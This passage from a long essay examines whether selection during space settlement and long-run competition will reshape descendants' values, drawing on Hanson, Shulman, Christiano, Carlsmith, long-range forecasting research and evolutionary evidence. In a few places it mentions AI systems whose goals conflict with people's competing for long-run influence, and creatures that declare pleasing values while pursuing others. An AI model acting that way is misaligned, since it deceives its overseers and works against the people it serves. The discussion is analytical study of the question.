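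The settlers who stay behind could have almost any motives. Selection at the front works weakly against leaving anyone behind, so they stay in spite of it. Hanson concludes that, for a long time, life in these regions would follow whatever "arbitrary" strategies the passing settlers happened to leave there. If two equally fast lineages each held half the front, and one left settlers at one oasis in ten while the other left them at one in a hundred, the first would hold about 91 percent of the oases where anyone had stayed. An inclination to stay would therefore become common behind the front, but the settlers who shared it might want things as different as gardens, prayer or endless war.

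This arbitrariness might not last, because distance protects an oasis from outsiders but not from competition among its own inhabitants. If they copied themselves freely, the direct desire for descendants could still spread within each oasis. Hanson says local selection might eventually favour some ways of staying put over others, but he leaves this outside his analysis.

Slower settlers might also arrive later and use whatever the first had rejected. In the 1998 paper, Hanson notes that this second wave could have quite different preferences. If it started from the same place and moved at 79 percent of the first wave's speed, it would have reached about half as much volume, because 0.79 cubed is 0.49. He considers the neglect of slower waves perhaps the paper's most serious gap.

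### Saving the stars for later

In a 2012 blog post, Shulman argued that settlers could keep other values even at the front of the expansion. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to use star systems to create rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. He argued that the Eudaimonians could also expand at nearly full speed if they waited to use the stars for happy lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies within reach.

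The Eudaimonians' seeds would hardly be any heavier than the Locusts', because every seed already needs a capable artificial mind, star charts and a huge library of technology. Shulman guessed that instructions to create happy lives later might add one part in a billion to the stored data and slow the seed by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind. Differences in the spacing of stars, or a few unlucky collisions, would matter more.

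If space were unlimited, even that disadvantage would eventually be decisive. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race must end. The benefit of burning resources for extra speed also falls as fewer empty oases remain. The Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last stars they reached, and those stars could support happy lives.

Hanson agreed in a comment that patient settlers could do this if they competed as aggressively as everyone else and waited to use an oasis until it was too far behind to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient. This is a good answer for a machine that follows stored instructions, but minds that learned and redesigned themselves on the way would be harder to keep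 patient.

Another commenter asked whether the probes might suffer. If every failed seed experienced running out of energy as starvation, the expansion could cause great misery before any happy lives began. Shulman expected probes to have little room for computation because they would consist mostly of fuel, engines and shielding.

Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, proposed a more general version of this idea while discussing AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. The assumption is that, for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain it about as much flexible influence, meaning influence it could later use for many different purposes. The name comes from game theory, where some proofs work by showing that one player could adopt the other's winning strategy.

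If the assumption held for all long-term values, selection would favour none of them, including the desire for descendants. A settler who wanted descendants, one who wanted music and one who wanted paperclips would all claim the same stars at the same speed, so each value's expected share would depend on how much its holders had at the start. Hanson could then be entirely right about how settlers at the front behave and still be wrong about their final goals.

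Selection would still remove impatience. Someone who builds a grand palace today has fewer resources left for settling space later. Christiano's simplest solution is to consider only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. Those who care less about the distant future would then start with a smaller share, but that share wouldn't keep shrinking. In the comments on his post, Wei Dai objected that this initial loss could be large, and that people might regret it if they thought more carefully about what they wanted. He also pointed out that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano agreed, saying he also worried about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future.

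Even if settlers with different values spread at the same speed, not every value would be present everywhere. Korolev, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies*, mixed two equally fit strains of baker's yeast and let them spread across a dish. Chance events at the colony's edge separated the mixture into sectors, each containing one strain. Settlers with equally competitive values might separate in the same way, so a traveller could cross thousands of light-years and meet only people with the same values.

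### When good values cannot copy the winner

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith asked when the strategy-stealing assumption fails. He distinguished such failures from races that every participant would rather stop. In an arms race, for example, both sides might prefer to keep fewer weapons and spend the savings on something else. A race for the stars can work the same way if everyone wants to use the stars afterwards but burns them for fear of losing. A reliable agreement would help all of them, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that more advanced civilisations could make one.

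Locusts would refuse to conserve resources, because they have no other use for them. Carlsmith imagines that burning a whole galaxy very inefficiently might get someone to the next one 1 percent faster. Even a paperclip maximiser would object, since it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips, but a locust would burn it. The 1 percent is only an example, and Carlsmith says he is no expert on the physics. In ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, he adds that those who want to use the resources would be in a worse bargaining position, because they have more to lose from the waste.

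Moral rules could also put a group at a disadvantage. A group that refuses to lie, steal or break treaties can't copy a rival that does all three. The winning strategy might even require something the group wants to prevent, such as a workforce that suffers, so the group could copy it only by causing some of that harm itself. Shulman's plan works best for people who judge the future by its total value and can accept harm early on for a better outcome later.

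A group with good values might want to keep fragile biological humans alive, and an enemy could threaten them. A rival without dependants wouldn't have this weakness. Having dependants wouldn't necessarily slow the group's expansion, since its seeds needn't carry anyone. But the group might have to divert resources to protecting its home or make concessions to an enemy that could reach it.

Some groups may also care less about what their successors want, so they wouldn't have to use resources to keep values from drifting. Shulman argued that copying instructions accurately takes few resources, but supervising minds that learn for thousands of generations might take many. A group that didn't care could let each colony redesign its minds in any way that made it faster. The group might then win the race without any of its original values surviving, so we could learn little from its success about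 which values had won.

Carlsmith adds that some values may be easier to persuade others to adopt, and that people who reflect less may act sooner. A group that never asks whether its methods cause suffering could get ahead of one that stops to check, even if the answer would horrify the first group.

These examples don't show that good values usually lose. Carlsmith admits that he is free to choose the rival, and that it would be surprising if no possible set of values had any advantage over his own. The dangerous rivals also have to arise, which he thinks could happen gradually if those who value power or growth partly for its own sake do slightly better than those who value it only as a means. A long series of colonies would give such rivals many chances to emerge.

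A successful locust wouldn't have to be mindless either. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith points out that real locusts and cancers are short-sighted and can't build spaceships. A civilisation that won a race between galaxies would need an excellent understanding of physics and minds capable of solving new problems. He thinks such a civilisation might be conscious if any sophisticated mind that models itself is conscious, but nobody knows whether that is true.

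### An illustration of how a small lead spreads

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that settlers keep every oasis they reach, so a faster group can gain only by reaching empty ones first. It also assumes that the frontier is a sphere expanding through evenly spaced stars, and that the faster group starts from one small spot on it.

The group spreads sideways as well as outwards. Let *v*f be its speed and *v*s the speed of everyone else. Settlers at the border have to move outwards at *v*s to keep level with their slower neighbours, and they can use the rest of their speed to move sideways. By Pythagoras, their sideways speed is √(*v*f² − *v*s²). With a 1 percent advantage, they move about 0.14 light-years sideways for every light-year outwards. But a sideways light-year covers a smaller angle as the sphere grows. Adding up these angles from the starting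 distance *r*₀ to a later distance *r* gives

angle = √((*v*f/*v*s)² − 1) × ln(*r*/*r*₀).

The border follows a logarithmic spiral. Korolev and colleagues derived this curve for competing microbes and tested it with yeast. Cells behind a colony's edge run short of nutrients and stop growing, so the interior still shows which strain arrived first. *Supplementary information for "Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies"* (2012) reports that the curve also fits a sector that a faster mutant formed in a bacterial colony. These experiments support the geometry, but they can't show whether interstellar settlers could hold their territory.

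The table shows how far the faster group would spread as the frontier moved from 10 to 100,000 light-years out, which would take about a million years at a tenth of the speed of light.

| Speed advantage | Angle swept on each side | Share of the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part in a trillion | Less than 0.001° | 4 parts in 100 billion |
| 0.01% | 7° | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 24° | 4% |
| 1% | 75° | 37% |
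| 2% | 106° | 64% |
| 5% | 169° | 99% |

If the Eudaimonians were slower by one part in a trillion, as Shulman guessed, they would lose almost nothing. If they were 1 percent slower, the faster group would take more than a third of the frontier, and at about 6 percent it would surround everyone else. The galaxy is closer to a disc than a sphere, but on a flat disc a 1 percent difference would give the faster group a similar share, about 42 percent.

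Slower settlers do much better in a race to settle space than they would in a well-mixed population, because they keep their territory and go on expanding in their own directions. In a well-mixed population, a one-in-a-million type with a 1 percent advantage could grow to half the total in about 1,400 generations. If each generation of settlers moved ten light-years farther out, they would take about 10,000 generations to reach 100,000 light-years, yet a group that was 1 percent faster would still hold only 37 percent of the frontier.

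The result depends heavily on assuming that the faster group starts in only one place. If fast groups arose in many places, so that no part of the frontier was more than 20 degrees from one of them, a 1 percent speed advantage would let them cover the whole frontier by the time it was about 12 times as far out as when they started. This is closer to Hanson's picture, in which many colonies vary their strategies. On the other hand, a faster group might die out by chance while it was still small.

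The calculation also supports Shulman's point about timing. With a 1 percent speed advantage, each tenfold increase in distance adds the same angle, about 19 degrees, but each increase takes in far more stars than the last. Suppose the Eudaimonians burned everything they had to match the Locusts' speed until they were 10,000 light-years out, then started saving. They would have burned only 0.1 percent of the stars within 100,000 light-years. If the Locusts then became 1 percent faster, they would hold less than 3 percent of the frontier at 100,000 light-years, instead of 37 percent.

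### What sets the size of the lead

Nothing can travel faster than light, so if a group's seeds already fly at 99 percent of that speed, a rival's can be only about 1 percent faster. At 99.9 percent, the limit is about 0.1 percent. Locusts would gain little by burning more fuel on long voyages between galaxies, where flight takes up most of the time.

Short hops leave more room for a lead, because settlers spend time growing at each stop. Suppose a hop of ten light-years takes about ten years, followed by a hundred years of growth. A group that could leave each oasis just over a year earlier would be 1 percent faster overall. If a colony's resources doubled every ten years, leaving 1 percent of them behind would delay it by between seven and eight weeks. A rival that left nothing behind would then be about 0.13 percent faster, enough to take between 5 and 6 percent of the frontier in the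 illustration. The delay would be longer if growth had slowed by the time the colony launched its seeds.

In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) calculated how much mass and energy a very fast expansion would need. If a civilisation turns a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and the rest into energy to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. Using half the mass as energy gives about 87 percent of light speed, and using 90 percent gives about 99.5 percent. Beyond that, extra energy adds very little speed, while collisions with dust and gas become more dangerous.

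Sandberg found that the resources used to gain speed would normally be a very small share of what the settlers could reach. But he noted that if all competitors had reached the maximum speed, each might launch huge numbers of probes in the hope that one of its own would arrive first. In principle, this could use up any amount of resources.

A group that immediately launches for a distant destination can also lose to one that gathers more resources first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources immediately launches probes towards a destination 200 light-years away. They travel at 83 percent of light speed and arrive after 240 years. A poorer group could manage only 55 percent of light speed at first, so it settles nearby systems and gathers their resources before launching. It can arrive after 214 years. The richer group could have won by using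 the same strategy.

The length of the voyages also affects how strongly selection acts. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably travel a million light-years in one trip, so his settlers go through many generations. Sandberg considers probes that fly directly to distant galaxies. With only a few generations, faster variants would have fewer chances to arise and spread, and the values of those who launched the first probes would matter more.

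### If settlers could conquer one another

Slower settlers keep their share only if they can defend it. Sandberg gives a reason to expect they could. A civilisation able to turn matter into energy could threaten to destroy its own resources before an invader captured them, so the invader would spend resources on an expedition and gain nothing. He notes that the threat wouldn't deter an invader that wanted something other than resources. Hanson adds that long-range weapons might be able to destroy an oasis using few resources, even though they couldn't capture it.

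One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80 percent chance that defence would have the advantage. Targets in space are far apart, and whoever arrives first can prepare while an attacker is still on the way. But the commenter also said that the most efficient large structures might be too slow to dodge an attack. Carlsmith is wary of confidence either way, since nobody has fought such a war.

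If attack had the advantage over defence, a small difference in speed would matter less than military strength. A group that had taken 63 percent of the frontier could lose all of it to better-armed neighbours. Groups that wanted to use their stars would have to spend much of their wealth on weapons, and they couldn't negotiate disarmament with a locust that enjoyed building weapons. They might still have an advantage because they would have kept their stars, while locusts that had burned every oasis behind them would have little left to fight with.

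Preventing locusts would be safer than fighting them, and Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need some limits on competition. He finds those limits frightening because they could include bans on creating certain kinds of mind or on leaving for other stars. A singleton could impose them, but only on settlers it could still catch. Hanson told Wei Dai in March 1998 that the effort needed to catch settlers would grow roughly exponentially with their head start.

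The deadline may come after the first departure, because people who leave later can overtake those who left earlier while technology is still improving. Sandberg calculates that on a voyage of a billion light-years at close to light speed, waiting a year is worthwhile if it increases the ship's speed by one part in a billion. Hanson likewise expects that richer and more advanced latecomers could defeat any early defectors as long as the region around Earth is growing rapidly. Once growth and invention slowed, latecomers would no longer have better ships than the settlers ahead of them.

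## How such predictions can be tested, and what past evolution shows

Each forecast depends on claims about selection, competition and minds, and people can check some of those claims now or within a few decades, even though nobody can wait a million years to see which forecast was right.

### What a test could be

One way to test a theory is to apply it to past evolution. For example, if selection removes every motive that doesn't help reproduction, it should already have removed some of those motives from apes and people. A clever theorist can usually explain a known fact in hindsight, so the test is most useful when the theorist works out the answer before looking.

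In the 1970s, the biologist Richard Alexander predicted what a mammal would be like if it lived as ants and termites do, in colonies where most members don't breed. Nobody had yet recognised such a mammal. He expected a burrowing animal in a dry part of the tropics, with hard soil to keep out predators and large tubers to eat. A zoologist in one of his audiences said that this sounded like the naked mole-rat. In 1981, Jennifer Jarvis, who kept colonies of mole-rats, reported that a single queen did the breeding. This is an impressive success for predicting social behaviour from natural selection and an animal's surroundings, although people remember it partly because it was right.

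Researchers can also test a long argument one premise at a time, as the experiments with evolved rewards begin to do, though such tests can undermine a forecast more easily than they can establish it. Suppose each of the four premises behind Hanson's conclusion has an independent 80 percent chance of being true. The chance that all four are true is then about 41 percent. An experiment that raised one premise's chance to 95 percent would raise the total only to about 49 percent, but an experiment that refuted one premise would defeat the argument.

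If selection favours people who consciously want children, as the physicist Charles Galton Darwin expected, fertility data should already show early signs of it. Hanson also considers whether a wave of alien settlers could have passed this way long ago. He thinks powerful weapons, and oases hidden from them, might explain why the universe looks untouched. But its untouched appearance is weak evidence about what settlers want, because it would look the same if nobody nearby had ever set out.

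Finally, forecasters can state their predictions conditionally. Hanson expects descendants to want descendants only if selection continues for long enough. A version that people could score might give the probability that, if a million artificial minds copied themselves freely for a hundred generations, most of them would want more copies as a final goal. If the condition were never met, the forecast would not be scored.

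The main predictions would be in trouble if people observed the following:

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Selection leaves only a direct desire for descendants | Minds that understand reproduction copy themselves freely in changing conditions, and those with several final goals keep leaving as many successors as those with one |
| Competition eliminates human-type minds | Engineers can separate and rent out mental faculties, but whole minds with friends and leisure still produce more per hour of computing |
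| Locusts outrun settlers with other values | Groups that save resources for later expand as fast as equally rich groups that save nothing |
| Somebody fixes values for a million years | Minds built to keep one goal drift away from it as they learn, despite resets, supervision and inspection |
| Useful social motives recur | Artificial minds of similar power, with no human culture to copy, cooperate for many generations without coming to care about one another |
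| Nobody can know | Forecasters who say in advance how motives will change beat simple rules of thumb for several decades |

Hanson's prediction is the hardest to disprove. He expects that creatures who want descendants will please those in power and declare whatever values make a good impression, so generous behaviour and friendly answers don't count against him. A fair test would have to inspect the creatures' minds, or put them in situations where kindness and reproduction required different actions and nobody seemed to be watching.

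### The agnostic position

Agnostics think forecasts lose accuracy so quickly over time that none about motives a million years ahead is worth much. Small errors compound, and unforeseen inventions change what people can do. Minds that edit themselves would make this worse, because each change would affect whoever decided on the next one. Suppose people made themselves less anxious and, as a side effect, more impulsive. They might then choose the next change carelessly, and after a thousand rounds it would be hard to guess what their successors were like.

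*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence on how quickly accuracy falls as the forecast period lengthens. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes, including secessions. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

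They graded each forecast with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and giving every event a 50% probability scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and well-educated non-specialists 0.057, a moderate advantage for the specialists (effect size 0.40). On borders, there was no real difference, with specialists at 0.097 and non-specialists at 0.092.

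Errors also grew two and a half times as fast in forecasts about borders as in those about nuclear weapons. When Tetlock and colleagues extended the trends, they found that forecasts about borders would become no better than a coin toss shortly after 50 years, while the nuclear specialists would still beat a coin toss after 100. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to commentators, describes the specialists' success at 25 years as a surprise.

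The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on three countries. A coin toss is also easy to beat when change is rare. Over 25 years, 12 percent of the nuclear questions ended in a change, and someone who had answered 12 percent every time would have scored about 0.10. The specialists still did better than that, even though that person would have needed to know the rate in advance.

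Older forecasts are harder to learn from. In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) complains that most arguments on the subject are anecdotal, with optimists listing old forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing failures. A proper experiment would take at least ten years to produce a result. Many old forecasts are too vague to score, and others concern quantities that nobody went on measuring. Some are clear enough to score. For example, Open Philanthropy quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was a little over 6.1 billion, so the forecast was 3 or 4 percent too high.

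Technology has been harder to foresee than population. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had a panel of experts judge the list, and they found that fewer than half had arrived as forecast. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, probably because forecasters could extrapolate from steady trends in the price and power of electronics.

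Nobody has such a record for forecasts about what people will want. Debate doesn't reliably make forecasters agree, either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and skilled generalists to debate threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. Neither group changed its views much. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* compares the long-range answers from such a tournament to opinion polls, because the answers measure what people believe and give little information about what will happen.

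The agnostics are right that a good record of forecasting 25 years ahead can't support much confidence in forecasts a million years ahead. But the same evidence shows that accuracy falls at different rates on different subjects. Tetlock and his co-authors suggest that the nuclear specialists did better because bomb engineering follows better-understood principles than border politics does. If so, a forecaster should ask which features of distant descendants depend on principles already understood.

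### What might be predictable anyway

In his 2008 chapter, Hanson concedes to the agnostics that most details of the distant future seem hard to foresee, such as the styles of music, art or fiction that people will prefer in the year one million, or the languages they will use. But biologists can predict the rough outlines of living things from hard physical limits and selection, because most creatures compete without much coordination. Hanson expects the same method to work for our descendants if they are similarly uncoordinated.

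Nothing travels faster than light, so minds that are close together will always be able to communicate more easily than minds that are far apart. Hanson infers that even very strange descendants will have some local beliefs, goals and plans that influence what happens nearby more than distant ones do. Local and distant goals will sometimes clash, which should lead to something like conflict, persuasion, promises and deals. This prediction needs hardly any assumptions about psychology, but it is too general to show whether these descendants will be recognisably human.

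Some readers of Hanson's book on uploads accepted that people can predict social behaviour in a world like ours, but denied that they can predict it in creatures much cleverer than themselves. In *Finale*, Hanson replies that social scientists would then be worse at predicting clever people than other people, which seems wrong to him. This reply works when the goal is known, but less well when the goal itself must be predicted. For example, anyone can predict that a brilliant trader who wants money will buy the cheaper of two identical shares.

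Hanson's method should work best for predicting behaviour that every successful competitor must share, such as leaving enough successors, and worst for predicting motives that can vary without affecting success. His claim about a direct desire for descendants falls in between, because it depends on whether such a desire leads to better choices than a mixture of drives.

Hanson's own estimate also shows how little a single outcome would settle. Suppose he gives his assumptions a 5 percent chance of fitting and a sceptic gives them 0.1 percent. Their Brier scores would both be almost perfect if the assumptions don't fit (0.0025 and 0.000001) and terrible if they do (0.90 and 0.998). A logarithmic rule gives each forecaster a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability they assigned to what happened. If the assumptions fit, this rule separates the two better, with penalties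 of 3.0 for Hanson and 6.9 for the sceptic. Tetlock and his co-authors recommend it for extreme risks because it penalises people who dismiss something that then happens.

They also suggest that rival schools design studies together and state beforehand how likely they think each result is. In their example, sceptics give a particular result a 10 percent chance and optimists give it 50 percent. An onlooker who began undecided and then saw that result should become about 83 percent confident in the optimists. Hanson and Millidge could make a similar bet about whether competing artificial minds will come to value their partners for their own sake. The bet would cover only one premise and a few years, but they could settle it.

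In *Axiological Futurism*, the philosopher John Danaher argues for a less ambitious kind of study, in which researchers map the values that future civilisations could hold and ask what might move a civilisation from one set to another. He observes that people who worry about the future usually expect great changes in technology but assume that values will stay much the same. History makes this a poor assumption, since most societies once treated slaves and women as morally inferior, and few people would defend that now.

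On his account, a set of values can change in three ways:

- People add something to the list of what is good or bad, or remove it.
- They widen or narrow the circle of beings that matter.
- They change the ranking of things or beings already on the list.

New arguments or new material conditions can change people's values. Danaher thinks it is probably no accident that countries abolished slavery after industrial machines had begun to replace some forced labour. He would look for such causes by comparing cultures, studying historical changes and running small psychological experiments.

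Danaher accepts much of the agnostic case. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he says that human history is a single event that nobody can rerun, and that people react to predictions about themselves. Somebody who hears that privacy will disappear, for example, may campaign to save it. He therefore recommends planning for a range of scenarios instead of forecasting one. A range of scenarios can help people notice outcomes that nobody had considered, but it can't be wrong in the way a forecast can, so it doesn't help much in choosing between Hanson and his critics.

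In *Predicting what future people value*, Jim Buhler argues that it is worth trying to predict how our descendants' values will differ from ours. Values have changed throughout history, and he sees no reason to expect the change to stop now. He also thinks researchers have already made progress on predicting values unlike ours, and he cites Hanson's work on settling space and Bostrom's on human evolution. He offers these points against the tempting view that the subject is a waste of time because future values will either resemble ours or be impossible to predict.

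A commenter asked what this progress consisted of, since nobody could yet have made a successful prediction. Buhler answered that Hanson and Bostrom had raised important considerations without settling the debate. He later said he had become more sympathetic to some version of the view he was criticising. He does show that future values could in principle be both different from ours and predictable. Showing that people can predict such values in practice would require a theory that had already worked, and past evolution is the only long record for checking one.

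### A million years of apes

The split between chimpanzees and bonobos is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on a timescale of one to two million years. The two species separated roughly that long ago, probably on opposite sides of the Congo River. At about 25 years a generation, each lineage has since gone through 40,000 to 80,000 generations, about as many as humans would over the same span in the future.

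Chimpanzees and bonobos now differ clearly in aggression. Researchers who pooled decades of observations counted 152 killings in 18 chimpanzee communities, including some that fieldworkers had only inferred or suspected, and one suspected killing in four bonobo communities. Male chimpanzees patrol their borders and sometimes kill neighbours, while bonobo groups often meet, feed together and groom one another. But a 2024 comparison found that male bonobos attacked or threatened other males nearly three times as often as male chimpanzees did, although the bonobos usually acted alone and seldom caused serious injury.

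Bonobos and chimpanzees also differ in sexuality and power. Bonobos have sex in many combinations of age and sex, often to ease tension over food, and females rub their genitals together as part of making friends. Chimpanzee sex is more closely tied to fertile periods. Female bonobos form alliances that can dominate males, while adult male chimpanzees generally dominate females.

Both species still have close bonds between mothers and young, rivalry over rank, alliances, play, fear of strangers and something like consolation after a fight. A million years or more of natural selection changed how strong these motives are and whom they concern, but the set of motives stayed much the same. A similar change in humans would be like a population in which everyone had the temperament of some unusual but recognisable people.

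This counts against the idea that a million years is enough by itself to make a lineage's drives alien. It doesn't test Hanson's main premise because, as far as anyone can tell, no chimpanzee or bonobo knows that sex leads to offspring. The comparison is also a single case. Many biologists think bonobos became more tolerant because food in their forests let females stay together, but nobody can repeat the separation to check.

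### Emotions that mammals share

Some motives have lasted far longer. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp described seven emotional systems in mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, grief at separation, and play. He and others found that electrically stimulating similar regions deep in the brain produced similar behaviour in different species. Rats still wrestled and chased one another after surgeons removed the outer layer of their brains, so the urge to play must come largely from older structures underneath. The last common ancestor of rats and humans lived between 75 and 100 million years ago.

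If these systems really are shared across species, basic drives have survived for about a hundred times as long as the forecast covers. Scientists disagree about what the similarity shows. LeDoux accepts that mammals share circuits for responding to threats, but argues that such a circuit needn't produce the feeling people call fear. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett doubts that each emotion has its own circuit. Their objections weaken the case for shared feelings more than the case for shared behaviour, since mothers in thousands of species protect and feed their young.

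Mammals have kept certain drives because the needs they serve have lasted. Every mammal begins life dependent on its mother's milk, and most have had predators to escape and mates to find. When a need goes away, the drive that served it can disappear too. Cuckoos, for example, lay their eggs in other birds' nests and have lost parental care because the hosts raise their young. An upload that never had a helpless infancy, and made adult copies of itself, would no longer have the needs that kept mammalian care in place.

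### Foxes that want company

Selection can work much faster when somebody chooses the parents. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia, and Lyudmila Trut ran the experiment for decades. Their team tested how pups reacted to an approaching human. They typically let about 5 percent of males and 20 percent of females breed, and gave the foxes little contact with people so that training wouldn't explain the results.

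The tamest foxes whined for attention, wagged their tails, and sniffed and licked their handlers. Foxes this tame made up 18 percent of pups by the tenth generation, 35 percent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent after about forty years. The team also bred a line for aggression. When mothers from one line raised pups from the other, the pups still behaved largely like their genetic parents.

A standard formula in genetics shows why the change was so quick. The change in a trait's average from one generation to the next is

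*R* = *h*²*S*,

where *S* is how far the chosen parents differ from the average and *h*² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit. Trut put the heritable share of the foxes' reaction to people at about 35 percent. If the trait followed a bell curve and the team chose parents perfectly, those parents would be about 1.7 standard deviations tamer than average. Their offspring would then be about 0.6 standard deviations tamer than the previous generation.

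The foxes' ancestors came from Canadian fur farms, where breeders had already kept foxes for decades, so they were less wild at the start than many accounts suggest. Critics have used this to question claims that selection for tameness also produced floppy ears and patchy coats. The evidence for a change in temperament is stronger, but the foxes didn't acquire a motive unlike anything in other animals. Fox pups already seek company, and selection seems to have preserved that tendency into adulthood, directed it at humans and reduced the fear that opposed it.

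### Ten thousand years of human DNA

For humans, the most direct evidence comes from ancient DNA. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) compared DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over a span of 18,000 years with DNA from 6,438 modern people. A gene variant can become common without selection, because its carriers migrated or by luck. The team therefore first used each person's genetic similarity to everyone else to predict which variants that person would carry. They then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction. If it did, and the trend ran in the same direction across times and places, selection was a likely cause.

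They found 479 places in the genome where they put the probability of selection above 99 percent. A looser threshold implied more than 3,800 episodes of selection. Outside a cluster of immune genes, the advantage ranged from 0.43 to 4.3 percent, with a median of 0.86 percent. At a constant advantage of 0.86 percent, the odds formula gives about 530 generations, or 13,000 years, for a variant to go from 1 percent of the population to half. A variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease had an advantage of 4.4 percent and rose from almost nothing to about 20 percent in the past 4,000 years, presumably because it protected its carriers from some infection.

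The anthropologist John Hawks had argued almost twenty years earlier that human evolution was speeding up, and in *How human evolution has been speeding up* (2026) he takes the new result as confirmation. Akbari and colleagues found that selection on immune and metabolic traits became stronger in the Bronze Age, when people had new diets and lived in larger groups near animals. But they found no such increase for psychiatric traits, and only a borderline one for behavioural traits.

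Whether selection has changed human behaviour is disputed, and the study contains evidence on both sides. The variants under selection accounted for about 5.7 times as much of the inherited variation in blood, immune and inflammatory traits as comparable variants would by chance. The figure was 1.23 for behavioural traits (95 percent confidence interval 0.99 to 1.46) and 0.99 for mental, psychiatric and nervous traits. The team therefore didn't detect a concentration of selection on behavioural or mental traits.

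Some polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, changed by about one standard deviation over the past ten thousand years. Scores for schizophrenia fell, and scores for measures of cognitive performance rose. Selection could have caused these shifts by slightly changing how common thousands of variants were, without making any single variant stand out.

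There are two reasons to be cautious about the scores. First, they come from modern industrial societies, and as Technology Networks' *Natural Selection Shaped Modern Human Genomes More Than Previously Thought* points out, a trait such as household income has no clear meaning in prehistory. A variant now linked to higher income may have spread because it helped people resist disease. Second, the scores can pick up differences between populations that have nothing to do with the trait. In 2019, two teams found that much of the earlier evidence for selection on height in Europe disappeared when they used data from a more uniform group of people. Only 18 of the 38 places in the genome reported by previous scans passed the new study's test, mostly because those scans hadn't fully allowed for mixing between populations.

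The method might also miss the changes that matter most over a million years. An advantage of just 0.035 percent per generation can make a very rare type common in that time, but the study's typical margin of error for a common variant was 0.17 percent, about five times as large. A gene that slightly increased its carriers' desire for children could therefore be on course to spread through most of the population, yet be undetectable in bones spanning ten thousand years.

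### How fast motives could change

If a polygenic score of this kind does measure temperament, natural selection can move an inherited tendency by about one standard deviation in ten thousand years, or 0.0025 standard deviations per generation. The fox breeders could have shifted temperament about 240 times as fast. At the slower rate, the change would add up to a hundred standard deviations in a million years, far outside the range of any living population. Evidence from apes suggests that selection doesn't keep pushing in one direction for that long. It speeds up when surroundings change, then slows, stops or reverses.

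The best guess is therefore that descendants who go on reproducing biologically, without breeding programmes or edited genes, will differ from us about as much as bonobos differ from chimpanzees. They might be much calmer or more violent than we are, or organise sex and family life in ways that would shock us. They would probably still recognise affection, jealousy, grief and play. The main reason to expect something stranger is that humans, unlike other apes, know that sex leads to children and can act on that knowledge.

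These rates don't carry over to minds that people can copy and edit. At one generation a day, 40,000 generations would take about 110 years. The heritable share in the breeder's formula is 1 for exact copies, instead of 0.35. If an employer could choose the best of a million variants and copy only that one, the average could move by almost five standard deviations in a single round. The next round would need new variants, which engineers could supply.

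Editing differs more fundamentally from the cases above because the intermediate versions don't have to be viable. Every ancestor of the bonobo had to survive and raise young, so no change could disable a drive that its carriers still needed. An engineer can delete a digital mind's drive in one step, test the result and restore the original if it fails. An engineer could remove even a drive that has lasted a hundred million years in an afternoon, or keep it unchanged for longer than mammals survive if somebody maintains a stored copy.

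## Whether selection already favours people who want children

Reliable contraception has let large numbers of people choose how many children to have, but only for a few generations. Human fertility over that period is the closest available test of the prediction that a direct desire for descendants will spread. If the prediction is right, people who consciously want children should have more of them than other people do and pass that desire on to them.

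### Darwin's forecast

Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, made a similar prediction in *The Next Million Years* (1952). About twenty years earlier, H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells had suggested in *The Science of Life* that a long fall in population might eliminate types of people unwilling to bear and rear children.

Most of Darwin's book is about how little people will change. According to The Spectator's review, *A Depressing World* (1952), he chose a million years because he thought nature usually takes about that long to produce a new species. He expected people to go on multiplying faster than their food supply in the meantime. In the words of Time's *Million-Year Prophecy*, the future would be "much like its deplorable past".

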